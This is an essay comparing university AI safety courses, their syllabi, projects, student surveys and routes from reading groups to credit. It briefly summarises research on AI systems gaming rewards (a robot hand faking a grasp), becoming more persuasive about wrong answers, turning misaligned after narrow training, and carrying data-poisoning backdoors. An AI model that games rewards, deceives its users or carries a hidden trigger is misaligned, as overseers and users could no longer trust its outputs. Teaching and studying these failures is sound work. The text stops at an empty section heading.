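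About half of that term went to idealised models of powerful AI. One was the optimal planner, an imaginary agent that always finds the actions with the highest expected reward. Another was universal induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that considers every explanation a computer could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can build either, but people can reason exactly about them. For example, they can work out whether an optimal planner would let someone switch it off, and whether changing an assumption changes the answer. The instructor accepted that real systems will differ from these ideals in crucial ways. The second half of the term covered practical techniques for language models.

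Barak organised his course around measurement and scale. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), written for prospective students, he proposed asking whether each safety problem gets better or worse as AI systems grow, and whether each remedy works better or worse. These systems keep growing in data, computing power, ability and reach, so a remedy that works only at today's size will not work for long.

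Human feedback shows why the question is useful. It depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as the tasks get harder, so on its own it should scale badly. As a guest speaker in Henderson's course, Barak presented more encouraging results, in which models became more resistant to attack when they used more computation to reason before answering. Adding computation to the initial training had not had the same effect.

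### Human feedback at Princeton and San Diego

Every course in the table teaches training from human feedback, but a single session can mean very different things. The method turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers helpfully. It usually has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, many thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
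3. They train the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty if it drifts too far from how it wrote before.

In the second step, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The scores therefore predict which answer people will choose and don't measure whether an answer is true.

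UC San Diego covered the whole method in one 80-minute class on 9 October 2025, along with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers written by people) and safety alignment in general. The class also included a student presentation on the specification for GPT models. That probably left time for little more than the method's three steps and perhaps the formula. The next class moved on to image generators.

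At Princeton, Henderson spent a full session of nearly three hours on reward design on 12 February, and most of its 18 suggested readings are about what goes wrong. One, by Krakovna and colleagues, collects cases of systems that satisfied their instructions in unwanted ways. In one case, a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object from human judgements of video learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Another reading, by Gao and colleagues, measures how long a system can safely be trained to raise its score from a reward model. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As training continued, the ordinary reward model's scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose and then fell.

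The following week continued from this problem to scalable oversight. The readings included a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, who found that training from human feedback can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

Students didn't read all of this. Two panels debated a total of two to four papers each week, and each student wrote only four reading responses during the term. Still, a Princeton student could finish the course with a fair idea of when the method fails. A San Diego student would know how it works and would have had much more practice attacking the models it produces.

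### A review of courses in Japan and abroad

In a survey to inform their own course in Japan, Tan and colleagues looked for courses that help students recognise how AI systems fail, plan tests for those failures and argue for remedies. They treat AI ethics as a separate but complementary subject.

They found that the university courses outside Japan share a core with three parts. Students first learn how the models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and finally do some evaluation themselves by designing tests or analysing failures. The six syllabuses above fit the second part well but the first less well, because Princeton and Harvard have no session on model foundations. The third part appears mostly in coursework. Only two of the six syllabuses have a session on evaluation, but students at Harvard and San Diego still tested models, so counting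 lecture titles understates how much evaluation is taught.

Two of the entries show how Japanese teaching leans towards ethics and AI literacy. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice" covers hiring, policing, health care and welfare through lectures, workshops and a short paper. The University of Tsukuba combines AI with ethics and social responsibility in electives from several departments. Tan and colleagues rate technical safety practice as "Limited" in the Tokyo course and "Limited / varies" in the Tsukuba electives.

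The review's sample is too small to support much of a national comparison. It has six foreign entries and only three from Japan, one of which is a group of non-credit workshops and seminars. The choice of entries matters even more than their number, because most of the foreign ones are courses on safety or trustworthy AI, while the Japanese ones are mainly about ethics and society. MIT's ethics teaching is also rated "Limited", so part of the gap is due to the type of course rather than the country. The review does suggest that a search of public Japanese listings found no good example of a technical safety course.

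Their account of Princeton also contradicts itself. The text says students in Hazan's seminar replicate or extend technical safety papers in coding projects, but the table rates the seminar's technical practice "Limited" and lists only readings, presentations and a final talk. The text also says all the foreign entries are rated "Yes" or "Partial–Yes" for technical practice, but the table gives neither rating to Princeton or MIT. Hazan's own description supports the table, since it mentions student presentations and talks by invited experts but no coding. Henderson's 2025 version does require a project with a hypothesis, data and metrics, so they may have mixed up the two courses.

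### Present harms or future systems

Instructors disagree most about whether to centre a course on harms from the AI systems people already use or on risks from more capable systems. The difference can be a few words in a course description. Hazan opened his by asking what "existential and social risks" modern AI poses. Henderson's 2025 version of the question asked about "safety risks".

Toronto's 2024 course description contains the fullest argument for studying the risks of future AI systems. The instructor accepted that privacy violations, unfair decisions, misinformation and unemployment are pressing problems, but argued that these harms follow directly from what people built the systems to do. In the instructor's view, artificial general intelligence may also be dangerous in areas its designers never thought to check, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare, and may pursue goals without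 human supervision. On this view, people need to work out what such systems could do, and what would motivate them, before anyone builds them.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds. If software bought to rank job applicants rejects qualified women, though the employer never asked for that, the harm comes from a badly specified goal or skewed data, which is close to what alignment researchers study. The second half of the argument is stronger, because a ranking program can't act outside the task its owner gives it.

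Other instructors look further ahead. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* covers why a superintelligence might not do what its operator intends, whether that could be catastrophic, and what might prevent it. It also covers why some people rank these risks with pandemics and nuclear war while others call them overhyped. Hazan's reading list also had a section of criticism, including François Chollet's 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and an article on the split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers.

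Lamparth's CS120 puts more emphasis on the present. According to its overview, the course focuses on current solutions and their limits, as published in computer science papers, and treats future risks as a secondary topic. One lecture is titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". An advantage of this approach is that students can check the claims by attacking an existing model and measuring how often the attack succeeds. The last lecture also covers the supervision of advanced AI.

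A note in the same syllabus gives another reason for caution about existential risk, which is that white men in rich countries have written much of the literature, especially on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Students are asked to consider how an author's position shapes his or her views. An argument isn't wrong because of who makes it, but a narrow group of authors may well overlook risks that fall mainly on other people. The note refers students with concerns to a Professor Barrett, who isn't among the listed lecturers, so Lamparth probably adapted it from another course, and I wouldn't treat it as his main reason for the course's design.

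Tan and colleagues start with present-day problems because students use generative AI long before they hear of AI safety. Students therefore first need a shared vocabulary and the habit of testing. False statements, leaked personal data and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model connected to other software) are already problems for hospitals, banks and schools. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI, in which 58% named unemployment. But their course later covers deceptive goals and systems that resist correction.

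Barak heard mostly from people who wanted more about the future. An employee of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, acknowledged a bias and asked that scheming take up a reasonably large part of the course. Others wanted material on how quickly AI might improve itself, or on basic obstacles to alignment. One such obstacle is that if people get only one chance to make a fully superhuman system safe, any plan that relies on observing one first will fail. Another suggestion was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. Barak noted its links to his own field of computational complexity but said he planned to keep the course "very empirical".

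The final schedule had sessions on scheming, with a speaker from Redwood, and on self-improvement, but nothing on agent foundations. Toronto's new course, by contrast, spends a week on agency and decision theory, including power-seeking. Liokumovich can teach this material as mathematics before there is a system to experiment on.

The disagreement is largely about how much experiments with current models can reveal about later ones. If the same failures recur in larger systems, a course built on present models prepares students for both. If new failures appear only when a system can plan and deceive well, students also need theory, or at least experiments that deliberately provoke such behaviour. Barak's question about scale doesn't settle this, but it leads students to consider the issue for each method separately. Wang dealt with the matter by waiting until the sixth week to hold his one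 lecture on existential threats, and asked students for their opinions after they had learned how the models work.

The boundary between the two kinds of risk also shifts over time. In winter 2024, Toronto's instructor said autonomous systems could plausibly arrive in the next few years. By October 2025, students in San Diego were presenting on agents that write code and operate computers, and a week later they presented on a benchmark for hijacking such agents.

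## How does an AI safety course work, and what do students gain from it?

Staff have described two courses in detail, from the first assignment to the last. Students in Barak's CS 2881R at Harvard were running experiments on language models before the first lecture in autumn 2025. At Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, students wrote no code in a seven-week elective in 2024. Most survey respondents in each course liked it. How much students learned is harder to establish, because neither university tested them before and after the course or compared them with people who hadn't taken it.

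### How Harvard chose its students

Barak explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he capped enrolment because he wanted to keep discussion workable and had limited computing power to offer. Demand was well above the cap. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants also had to submit a "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture, and staff chose among them by homework score, interest and background.

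The homework was to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first trained models on insecure code, and the models then generated statements such as that AI should enslave humans. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in much smaller models by training only a small add-on to each one on other data, such as risky financial advice. Their version is cheap enough for homework, and Barak reimbursed up to $40 of computing costs.

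Anyone who finished the assignment had shown they could train and test a model. They had also given up part of their summer with no guarantee of a place, so the class was unusually motivated from the start.

About 70 students got in, or 65 by Harvard's official count. Cross-registration by MIT students might explain the gap, though this is unconfirmed. There were roughly four forms for every place, but the true odds of getting in were probably better, since a form takes minutes and some of the 274 people who submitted one may never have done the homework. Only about a fifth of the graduate students were doing doctorates, so this "research seminar" consisted mostly of undergraduates and master's students.

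### A week in the course

Students did the reading on Perusall, a website where a class can comment on a text together. Barak read the comments to see what had confused people. The class then met for a lecture, a discussion and a short experiment that a group of students had prepared.

Three students, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, wrote up the first week. The readings presented opposing views of the future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, and will spread slowly through fields where mistakes are dangerous. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which self-improving AI systems become superhuman within about five years. Students asked why the scenario was so specific, and whether any technology could spread that fast. Wang answered that the danger in the scenario comes from competition and from use inside AI laboratories, so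 the public wouldn't need to adopt each new system.

Valerio Pepe then presented an experiment that reversed the homework. He tested whether training on good answers in one area would make a model better elsewhere, just as training on bad answers can make it worse. He expanded 50 questions on bioethics into 6,000 and had a small Llama model answer them, with instructions to follow four principles of bioethics. He then trained the same model on its own answers, leaving out the instructions. Its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4. The test was weak because another copy of the same small model did the scoring.

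Pepe also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary prompts that were not specifically about ethics, and its alignment score rose from 76.6 to about 87.9. This gain isn't comparable to the first, because the second test used different questions and a stronger judge. But it raises the possibility that the first gain may have come from training the model on its own writing, whatever the subject. To find out, Pepe would need to test both versions on the same questions with the same judge.

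Barak was pleased with these presentations. He wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that researchers usually hear only about finished work, and that hearing about dead ends may be more useful to them. But the format was easily disrupted. In the week on model specifications, students spent so long writing their own that the experiment had to wait until the following week.

The experiments were also optional and earned no marks, but a group volunteered nearly every week, and students published 11 posts about the course on LessWrong.

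### From replication to research paper

Students had two main assignments. For the midterm, each group chose one of five papers, recreated one of its results and added a small variation, such as different prompts, another model or another dataset. The course reimbursed about $50 per group.

The final project ran from early November to 3 December. Students, mostly in groups of two to four, wrote a paper of 5 to 10 pages in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and presented a poster a week later. They could extend a replication or attempt open-ended research. About two weeks in, each group wrote a one-page proposal and met a teaching assistant. Most groups chose Rinberg, who had to limit each meeting to half an hour.

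The course had about 23 final projects, each with up to $500 available, for a maximum cost of around $11,500. Most groups spent far less. Rinberg also collected a long list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five groups used one. He wasn't sure the list had been worth the effort, although he would probably make it again.

He assigned replications because he wanted work that is hard to do but easy to check. To recreate a paper's main figure, students have to understand the method, get the model running and measure the right thing. The grader can then compare their figure with the published one. Original projects have no published result to compare against, so staff judged them on the literature review, the design of the tests and the "theory of change", an account of how the work could eventually make AI safer.

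Researchers often publish the code for their papers, so a student assigned to replicate one could ask an AI coding tool to rerun the code. Barak encouraged students to use AI and expected more ambitious work in return. The variation guarded against copying because nobody had published its result, but the lack of a published result also made marking harder. Rinberg thought the assignment was decent for 2025 but that better tools might eventually make it too easy.

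A mismatch with the published figure is also hard to grade, because the students may have made a mistake or the original result may not hold up. According to the abstracts on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), one group's final project trained 175 copies of a model to study backdoors, also called Trojans, that enter through the training data. When about 3.6% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor worked half the time. Near that level, identical data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others. A group that trained only one copy might have reported either outcome in good faith.

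Another group repeated an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and test whether the model can detect and name it. The students got this to work 20% of the time in a small open model, but success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A third project tested five models on drafting legal complaints for people without lawyers. The share of case law that was invented ranged from 5% to more than 30%, depending on the model.

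These summaries are the students' own, and their papers were graded for the course but not peer-reviewed. Still, the work fits the role Rinberg sees for universities. He thinks many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics can find out when those methods stop working.

### What staff and students would change

Rinberg would keep the number of assignments and the general structure. He would start the final projects earlier, publish the marking criteria when setting the work, and check the reading a little more strictly. He would also give the weekly presenters clearer guidance and some credit, perhaps by letting a presentation replace the midterm.

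Students had noticed the same problems. Some learned about the projects too late to plan for them, and one group wasn't sure how closely its replication had to match the original. One student complained that messages, readings, assignments and the syllabus were on different websites. Another warned that with more than 150 pages of reading, people start skimming early.

Students' most common request about content was for more technical work. Several wanted problem sets, more small projects or deeper lectures on methods such as interpretability. One had enjoyed the entry homework and was surprised that the class itself was built around reading. Barak had worried about the same thing early in the term.

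The harshest criticism came from a student who wrote that the course took the AI industry's safety work "as gospel". Barak also works part-time at OpenAI, and many of the guests came from AI companies. The student wanted guests to face more questions and thought that recording nearly every class for YouTube discouraged controversy. Few classmates seem to have felt inhibited, since 27 of the 29 who answered said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But in his informal survey, Rinberg also found a fairly strong desire for more time to challenge speakers, so others shared the complaint about discussion.

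Another university would need the right staff to copy the course. Rinberg says he spent a lot of time on it, and anonymous comments in the official evaluation credit one teaching fellow with much of the work. Rinberg expects later versions to take less time, because the materials now exist, and a grantmaker has offered help with administrative costs. He also doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been an ordinary undergraduate class. Staff gave loose instructions and played down grades, which works only when students want to learn.

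### Shibaura's course without programming

Tan and colleagues designed their course for a more mixed group. Exchange students, including undergraduates, could join, and some students had very little background in machine learning. The 35 students worked in seven fixed groups. They met for three and a half hours on Wednesday mornings for seven weeks, which counted as a normal 14-week semester.

A typical session had six parts:

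1. The instructor set out the day's goals and two or three guiding questions (5 minutes).
2. The class heard a lecture, an invited talk or both, with pauses to discuss points in pairs (100 minutes).
3. Students took a break (10 minutes).
4. Each group worked on an assigned topic and prepared a short slide presentation (60 minutes).
5. Groups presented and questioned one another (30 minutes).
6. The instructor summed up and introduced the next reading (5 minutes).

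The first two weeks covered machine learning and generative models. Week three introduced alignment and included a talk on how to build a transformer, the design behind most language models. In week four, groups gave midterm presentations and heard a talk on agent foundations and corrigibility, a system's tendency to accept correction. Weeks five and six went further into alignment, evaluation and governance, and students gave final presentations in week seven.

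For the midterm, each group picked a failure, such as a model inventing facts, and sketched how to test for it and reduce it. The final project was a research plan on a topic no other group had chosen. Groups had to explain who might be harmed, how to test for the problem, what would count as success and why the proposed remedy made sense. The written report had to be longer than two pages.

Attendance counted for 20% of the mark, the midterm project for 30% and the final project for 50%, and students needed more than 60% to earn credit. Students did both projects in teams, so someone with perfect attendance could pass with just over half of the project marks, even if teammates had done most of the thinking. The marks were therefore not a reliable measure of what each student had learned.

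Tan and colleagues left out programming because the students' backgrounds varied so much that coding exercises would have suited some and shut out others. They also wanted to teach skills that carry over to product reviews and policy discussions, where people need to spot a risk and ask for the right test but may never run it. A course like this is also cheap, because it needs no computing budget and no staff to fix students' code.

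The drawback is that students never find out whether their plans work. A Shibaura group could have proposed a sensible test of whether a model detects changes to its internal activity, but it would have had to run the test, as the Harvard group did, to learn that the answer changes with the wording of the prompt.

| | Harvard, autumn 2025 | Shibaura, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 to about 70 | 35 |
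| Admission | Entry homework, interest and background | Open elective, including exchange students |
| Planned class time | 13 sessions, about 36 hours | 7 sessions, 24.5 hours |
| Programming | Before and throughout the course | None |
| Midterm | Replication of a paper, with a variation | Group presentation on one failure |
| Final project | Paper of 5–10 pages and a poster | Research plan of more than 2 pages and a presentation |
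| Money for computing | About $50 per midterm group, up to $500 per final project | None needed |

Some Shibaura students still wanted code. According to Tan and colleagues, most of them wanted short demonstrations that show a failure, rather than full programming labs. The instructors planned to add five-to-eight-minute demonstrations, along with introductory videos and a quiz for students with weaker backgrounds.

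They also planned to cut the three invited talks to one or two, because some students wanted more time for lectures and discussion. At Harvard, guest speakers were among the most popular parts of the course. That course had more class hours, and its guests included well-known researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the two reactions don't really conflict.

### What students reported

Harvard's official evaluation was filled in by 44 students, many of whom skipped questions. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 28 called it excellent or very good. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Feedback on students' work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average, and one student wrote "Barely any feedback".

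The course wasn't especially demanding. Students reported working about five and a half hours a week outside class on average. Ten of the 32 who rated its difficulty called it easy or very easy, and five called it difficult. The light workload may have helped the course's ratings, although several students said they wanted more to do.

Twenty-one of the 69 students answered Rinberg's informal survey. He had ChatGPT summarise the replies, and the summary lists themes but not how many students raised each one. Some students probably answered both surveys, so these 21 replies can't simply be added to the other survey's 35. The informal survey is useful mainly for the students' suggestions.

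Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", eight chose "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". The question didn't cover the direction of the effect, so a student who decided that AI safety was too speculative could have ticked the same box as one who decided to make a career of it.

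The students' written comments ranged from enthusiasm to indifference. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it. Another took some risks more seriously but still expected the main harms to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third had not changed their views much but had gained "the language to talk about it a little better".

At Shibaura, 19 of 35 students answered the survey, and 16 of them were satisfied. They also rated how far they had achieved three learning goals: the fundamentals of machine learning, the range of its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. For each goal, 16 said they had achieved it at least somewhat, one was neutral and two answered "not at all achieved".

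On each goal, two students gave the lowest answer, possibly the same two each time, though the published totals can't confirm this. Tan and colleagues point to weak backgrounds, the compressed timetable and the lack of coding, which are all plausible explanations. But only one of the 19 students reported being dissatisfied, so on each goal at least one student who reported achieving nothing was neutral or even happy about the course. Someone may have read the scale backwards.

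Tan and colleagues also claim a little more than they measured. They say students reported more confidence in planning evaluations and remedies, the main aim of the course, but none of the five rated questions covered this. The closest question was about ethics and safety reasoning, and a student could answer it positively without being able to design a test.

### Why the ratings don't measure learning

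The missing survey answers alone make these results very uncertain. Shibaura's true satisfaction rate was 46% (16 of 35 students) if everyone who skipped the survey was dissatisfied, and 91% if they were all satisfied. The same calculation for Harvard's question about future plans gives a range from 28% to 78% of the 65 enrolled students. The true figures are unlikely to be at either extreme, but students who liked a course may well be more willing to fill in its survey.

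Harvard's students were also far from typical before the course began. All of them had completed a technical assignment over the summer to get in, and Chooi already helped run the university's AI safety student group. If he takes a job in the field, the course may be part of the reason, or he may have done so without it. Rinberg acknowledges that the course confirmed an existing interest for some students.

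Students' reports of their own learning are a separate problem, because a clear lecture can make students feel they understand a method they couldn't use. A better check would be to give students a description of an unfamiliar AI system at the start of the course and ask how it might fail and how they would test it. They would do a similar task at the end, and graders would mark both sets without knowing which was which. Shibaura did no such check in 2024, but Tan and colleagues say they plan to add tests before and after the course and to assess student work against fixed criteria.

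Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the course caused it, because students in 2025 could also learn about AI from the news, other classes and daily use. A comparison group would show how much people improve without the course. Harvard's departmental average can't serve as that comparison, because it measures how much students liked their courses, and many of those courses had no entrance test.

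Harvard is well placed to run a proper comparison because it has more applicants than places. Staff could set a minimum standard on the entry homework and draw lots among everyone who met it. A year or two later, they could ask those who got a place and those who didn't what they had studied, published and done for work. With about 70 places a year, the study could detect only a large effect, but combining several years would help. The 2025 applicants can't be used for this comparison because staff picked the ones who looked strongest.

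### Evidence from after the courses

The clearest later result comes from Shibaura, where one of the seven groups developed its final project into a peer-reviewed paper for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Workshop papers are usually held to a lower standard than papers in the main programme, and the instructors call the case anecdotal. But it shows that a course without programming can lead to research, at least when a group keeps working on its idea.

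Harvard's students left a larger public record, with 19 project abstracts on the course site as well as the LessWrong posts. Rinberg and his colleagues encouraged public work partly so that students would have something to show employers. The course may not account for all of this work, since one project lists eight authors, twice the usual maximum for a group, and may have drawn on work or people from outside the class.

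A list of abstracts also can't show which projects continued after December, and the surveys recorded students' intentions rather than their later careers. Of the 30 Harvard students who answered, 26 rated the course very good or excellent at pointing towards a possible dissertation topic or research laboratory. Most of the class weren't doctoral students, so many would have to enter a doctoral programme before they could turn such a topic into a dissertation.

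The course ran again in autumn 2026, and Niekum's at UMass Amherst also has a confirmed second run. Students' lecture notes in *ML Theory seminar* (2026), part of a blog Barak writes for, cover sessions on cyberattacks, self-improving AI and economics. The new class again includes students with relevant experience. Idil Ada, a second-year undergraduate, was already researching how well models resist jailbreaks, and another student had been a machine learning engineer at Meta.

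Harvard compiled last year's official evaluation on 24 December, so ratings for the second run probably won't exist before the end of term. Those ratings could show whether staff fixed the late deadlines and limited feedback. To learn whether the course changes students' careers, someone would have to contact the 2025 students again, ideally along with some rejected applicants.

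## How do student reading groups become courses for credit?

Student reading groups rarely become courses for credit, as far as public records show. Searches in October 2026 found no university or course page that describes a for-credit AI safety course that began as a student reading group. The nearest case is UC Berkeley's Introduction to AI Safety, a course taught by students. A Berkeley reading group also offers credit, but two professors and a doctoral student organise it.

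### The usual reading group

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is a typical programme. Participants meet weekly for eight weeks in small sections, each with an experienced teaching assistant. They have no work between meetings and get no credit. The summer 2026 curriculum has nine topics, starting with a self-paced introduction to machine learning and ending with research and careers. Two of the others are outer alignment (whether the goal developers specify is the one they intend) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues the specified goal). Another session covers threat models, such as bioterrorism and AI systems that seek power, and one on governance includes tort law and American export controls.

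Groups elsewhere differ mainly in how they divide the time. Meetings at Purdue University include half an hour for reading and an hour for discussion led by senior club members (*AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course, "Intro to AI Safety Seminar"*, 2026). BAIST (2025), the student group at Brown University, planned about an hour of each for its AI policy programme. AI Safety UCI (2026), the group at UC Irvine, provides dinner. Reading during the meeting suits a group that can't penalise anyone for arriving unprepared.

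The groups are alike partly because many of their curricula derive from AGI Safety Fundamentals (later AI Safety Fundamentals, or AISF), a reading course by the researcher Richard Ngo that BlueDot Impact now runs. In 2022 TW123 and colleagues credited it with filling a gap in AI safety education. The organiser of *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, another eight-week group, planned sessions "roughly based on AISF". Groups also borrow from one another. The Berkeley student group BASIS started with the Harvard group's syllabus for its policy fellowship and added its own material.

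Even with a ready-made curriculum, starting a group takes time. *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, that used BlueDot's materials. The course took about 150 hours of work and drew around nine people a week. The organiser thought it was well worth it and planned to run it again the next semester.

### A student-led course under a faculty sponsor

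A reading group usually involves too little work to earn credit. The University of California counts one unit as about three hours of work a week for a term, or roughly 45 hours in a 15-week Berkeley semester. A group that holds eight two-hour meetings with no homework involves 16 hours of work, so it would have to run for longer, set work between meetings, or both to earn one unit.

Berkeley students can teach a course for credit if a professor sponsors it. These courses are known as DeCals, after the Democratic Education at Cal programme that lists them. A proposal form that UC Berkeley students submitted for an unrelated course shows what the university asks for:

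1. The students write a syllabus and answer a few set questions about the course.
2. A professor agrees to act as sponsor and writes a letter of support.
3. A worksheet sets out how many units the course is worth.
4. The sponsoring department keeps the signed form and sends a copy, with the other documents, to the Academic Senate's committee on courses. The dean may require a copy too.
5. The students can also list the course with DeCal, which has its own deadlines.

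The last step is optional, so someone who searches only DeCal's listings could miss an approved course.

Reading groups usually offer credit through a general course number for group study. For example, UC Berkeley offers INFO 98 as a pass/fail course for one to four units, with no final exam, and students can take it more than once. However, according to UC Berkeley's *Computer Science*, courses for the computer science major must carry at least three units and a letter grade, and courses numbered 195 to 199 don't count. Students would therefore take a pass/fail DeCal in addition to the courses their major requires.

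Much about Berkeley's Introduction to AI Safety is unclear, but Tan and colleagues describe it as a student-led undergraduate course with readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. They rate its technical practice as required and substantive. The projects therefore involve more work than a typical reading group, though less than the original research at Harvard.

Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 page for the course, so students probably taught it, or planned to, around then. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, almost certainly BASIS under a slightly different name, also mentions a DeCal course in an undated profile but gives no details. The sponsor, number of units, enrolment and full list of terms are unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the course grew out of a reading group.

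Similar cases may exist at other universities. One search for a student-taught AI safety course for credit at Carnegie Mellon found none, but that is weak evidence. It is unclear whether Stanford has such a course. Its CS120 isn't an example, because Lamparth was the main lecturer and nothing links the course to a student group.

### Credit through independent or group study

A student can also get credit through independent study, without creating a course. The student finds a professor willing to supervise, they agree on a reading list and a piece of work to hand in, and the department enrols the student under an independent-study course number. This suits one or two people, but a whole group would need either a separate arrangement for each student or a course number that covers group study.

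UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) describes a graduate reading group that offered credit through a group-study course, Stat 298. Will Fithian of the statistics department and Wes Holliday of philosophy organised it with Sean Richardson, a doctoral student in statistics. In spring 2026 the group planned to meet on 15 Fridays to discuss one or two papers a week after a 45-minute presentation by a member. A limited number of participants could enrol for two units, which required them to attend regularly, take part in discussions and complete a group project.

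Each meeting lasted an hour and a half, for a total of 22.5 hours over the semester. Two units represent about 90 hours of work, so reading, preparation and the project had to make up roughly three-quarters of it.

Professors helped organise the group, so it wasn't a student reading group that became a course. But a student group could copy the arrangement if it found a willing professor. Only participants who wanted credit would need to enrol, and everyone else could keep coming as before.

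### Adoption by a professor or a master's programme

A professor can take over a group's syllabus, add assessment and offer it as a seminar or special-topics course. From then on, the professor decides what to teach and who gets in. A group may instead persuade a professor to design a new course, but that is harder to document, since a syllabus rarely records who asked for the course.

At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and Barak's course appear to be separate efforts. AISST runs its own introductory fellowship, and *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* credits Barak with organising the course material. Some students took part in both. In a joint post, Chooi, Siwek and Wang gave their reasons for enrolling in the course. Chooi, who helps run AISST, hoped to learn about threats he might have overlooked, and Siwek wanted a "more academically grounded perspective".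 Some overlap is to be expected, because students who already read about AI safety in their spare time are the most likely to take a course on it. Having group members as students or teaching assistants doesn't mean that the group became the course.

A master's programme can bring in teaching from an outside organisation. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre in Paris, says it offers accredited courses at the École normale supérieure (ENS) and in MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. It calls them the first and only accredited AI safety courses in France. Neither institution's course pages have confirmed these claims. CeSIA also says its work began with ML4Good, a series of intensive bootcamps, so the courses may not have started as a reading group.

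### What credit changes

The clearest change is that someone has to decide whether each student has done enough to earn credit. A reading group can be lenient, as at UC Irvine, where the group will consider anyone for membership who reads about half the material alone or completes BlueDot's course. Stanford (2024) set weekly quizzes for CS120, required attendance and graded a final project. Credit can also involve less assessment, as in Berkeley's interpretability group, which asked only for attendance, participation and a project.

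Prerequisites change less than one might expect when a reading group becomes a course. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* already expects applicants to know about deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a network in small steps. The group may also sort its sections by experience, so beginners don't have to keep up with doctoral students. A course with a single weekly class can't do that as easily, so its instructor has to set one level for everybody or, as Shibaura did, leave out programming.

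Professors also gain some control over the content. A group can rewrite its programme whenever it likes. MIT AI Alignment's spring 2026 session "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" had become "Trends & Timelines" by the summer. Students have to send the syllabus for a Berkeley DeCal to a department and a Senate committee, which probably discourages late changes to the overall plan. Individual readings can stay flexible, though, and the organisers of the interpretability group told participants that the list might change to suit their interests, even though some were earning credit.

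Credit should help a programme survive after its organisers graduate, but how much it helps depends on how the programme gets credit. With a student-led course, the group-study number stays in the catalogue, but the course still needs new student teachers and a willing sponsor, so it is closer to a special-topics course than to a permanent listing. A professor will usually stay longer than a student, but a course that depends on one professor can end when that person leaves or loses interest. Reading groups can also survive without credit, because a new organiser can restart one with BlueDot's curriculum or another group's syllabus.

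### What a group can lose

A group that becomes a course may have to turn away people from outside the university. AISST's fellowship sometimes takes students from other Boston-area universities, and it welcomes professionals. Stanford didn't let students from other universities even audit CS120. This matters most for people at universities with no AI safety course, who may have nowhere else nearby to study the subject.

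Reading groups also recruit people into AI safety careers, which can conflict with grading. Brown's policy programme is meant to give participants the knowledge to begin a career in AI safety, and UC Irvine's programme is meant as a first step towards a career in technical research. Recruiting is fine in a voluntary club, but in a course for credit, a student who finds the arguments for catastrophic risk unconvincing needs to be confident that saying so won't affect the grade.

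The content may change too. MIT's group spends a full session on threat models and another on governance, while most of the university syllabuses compared earlier leave out at least one of these topics. A professor who adopted a group's programme might well drop some of this material to make room for technical work.

Groups can grow without credit, which may be one reason so few seek it. In spring 2023 BASIS ran a research programme that brought together 12 researchers from universities, nonprofits and Anthropic with 38 participants from Berkeley and elsewhere (BASIS, 2023). It planned to run the programme across several universities that autumn. The group has also received outside money, including a $227,000 grant that Good Ventures lists. The programme gave students supervised projects, which few reading groups offer, and it could admit people from other universities without asking a Berkeley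 committee.

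## Is AI safety a track, a degree or a required course anywhere?

So far, hardly any university offers AI safety as a track or degree, or requires a course in it. Searches in October 2026 found no taught degree with "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in its name that was open to applicants, and no track with either name. The University of Florida is developing a master's degree in AI safety. The University of Chicago will require a course that combines safety with security and governance, but its first students don't start until autumn 2027. AI ethics is much further along, with its own degrees and a required course in more than a third of American AI majors.

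### What American AI majors require

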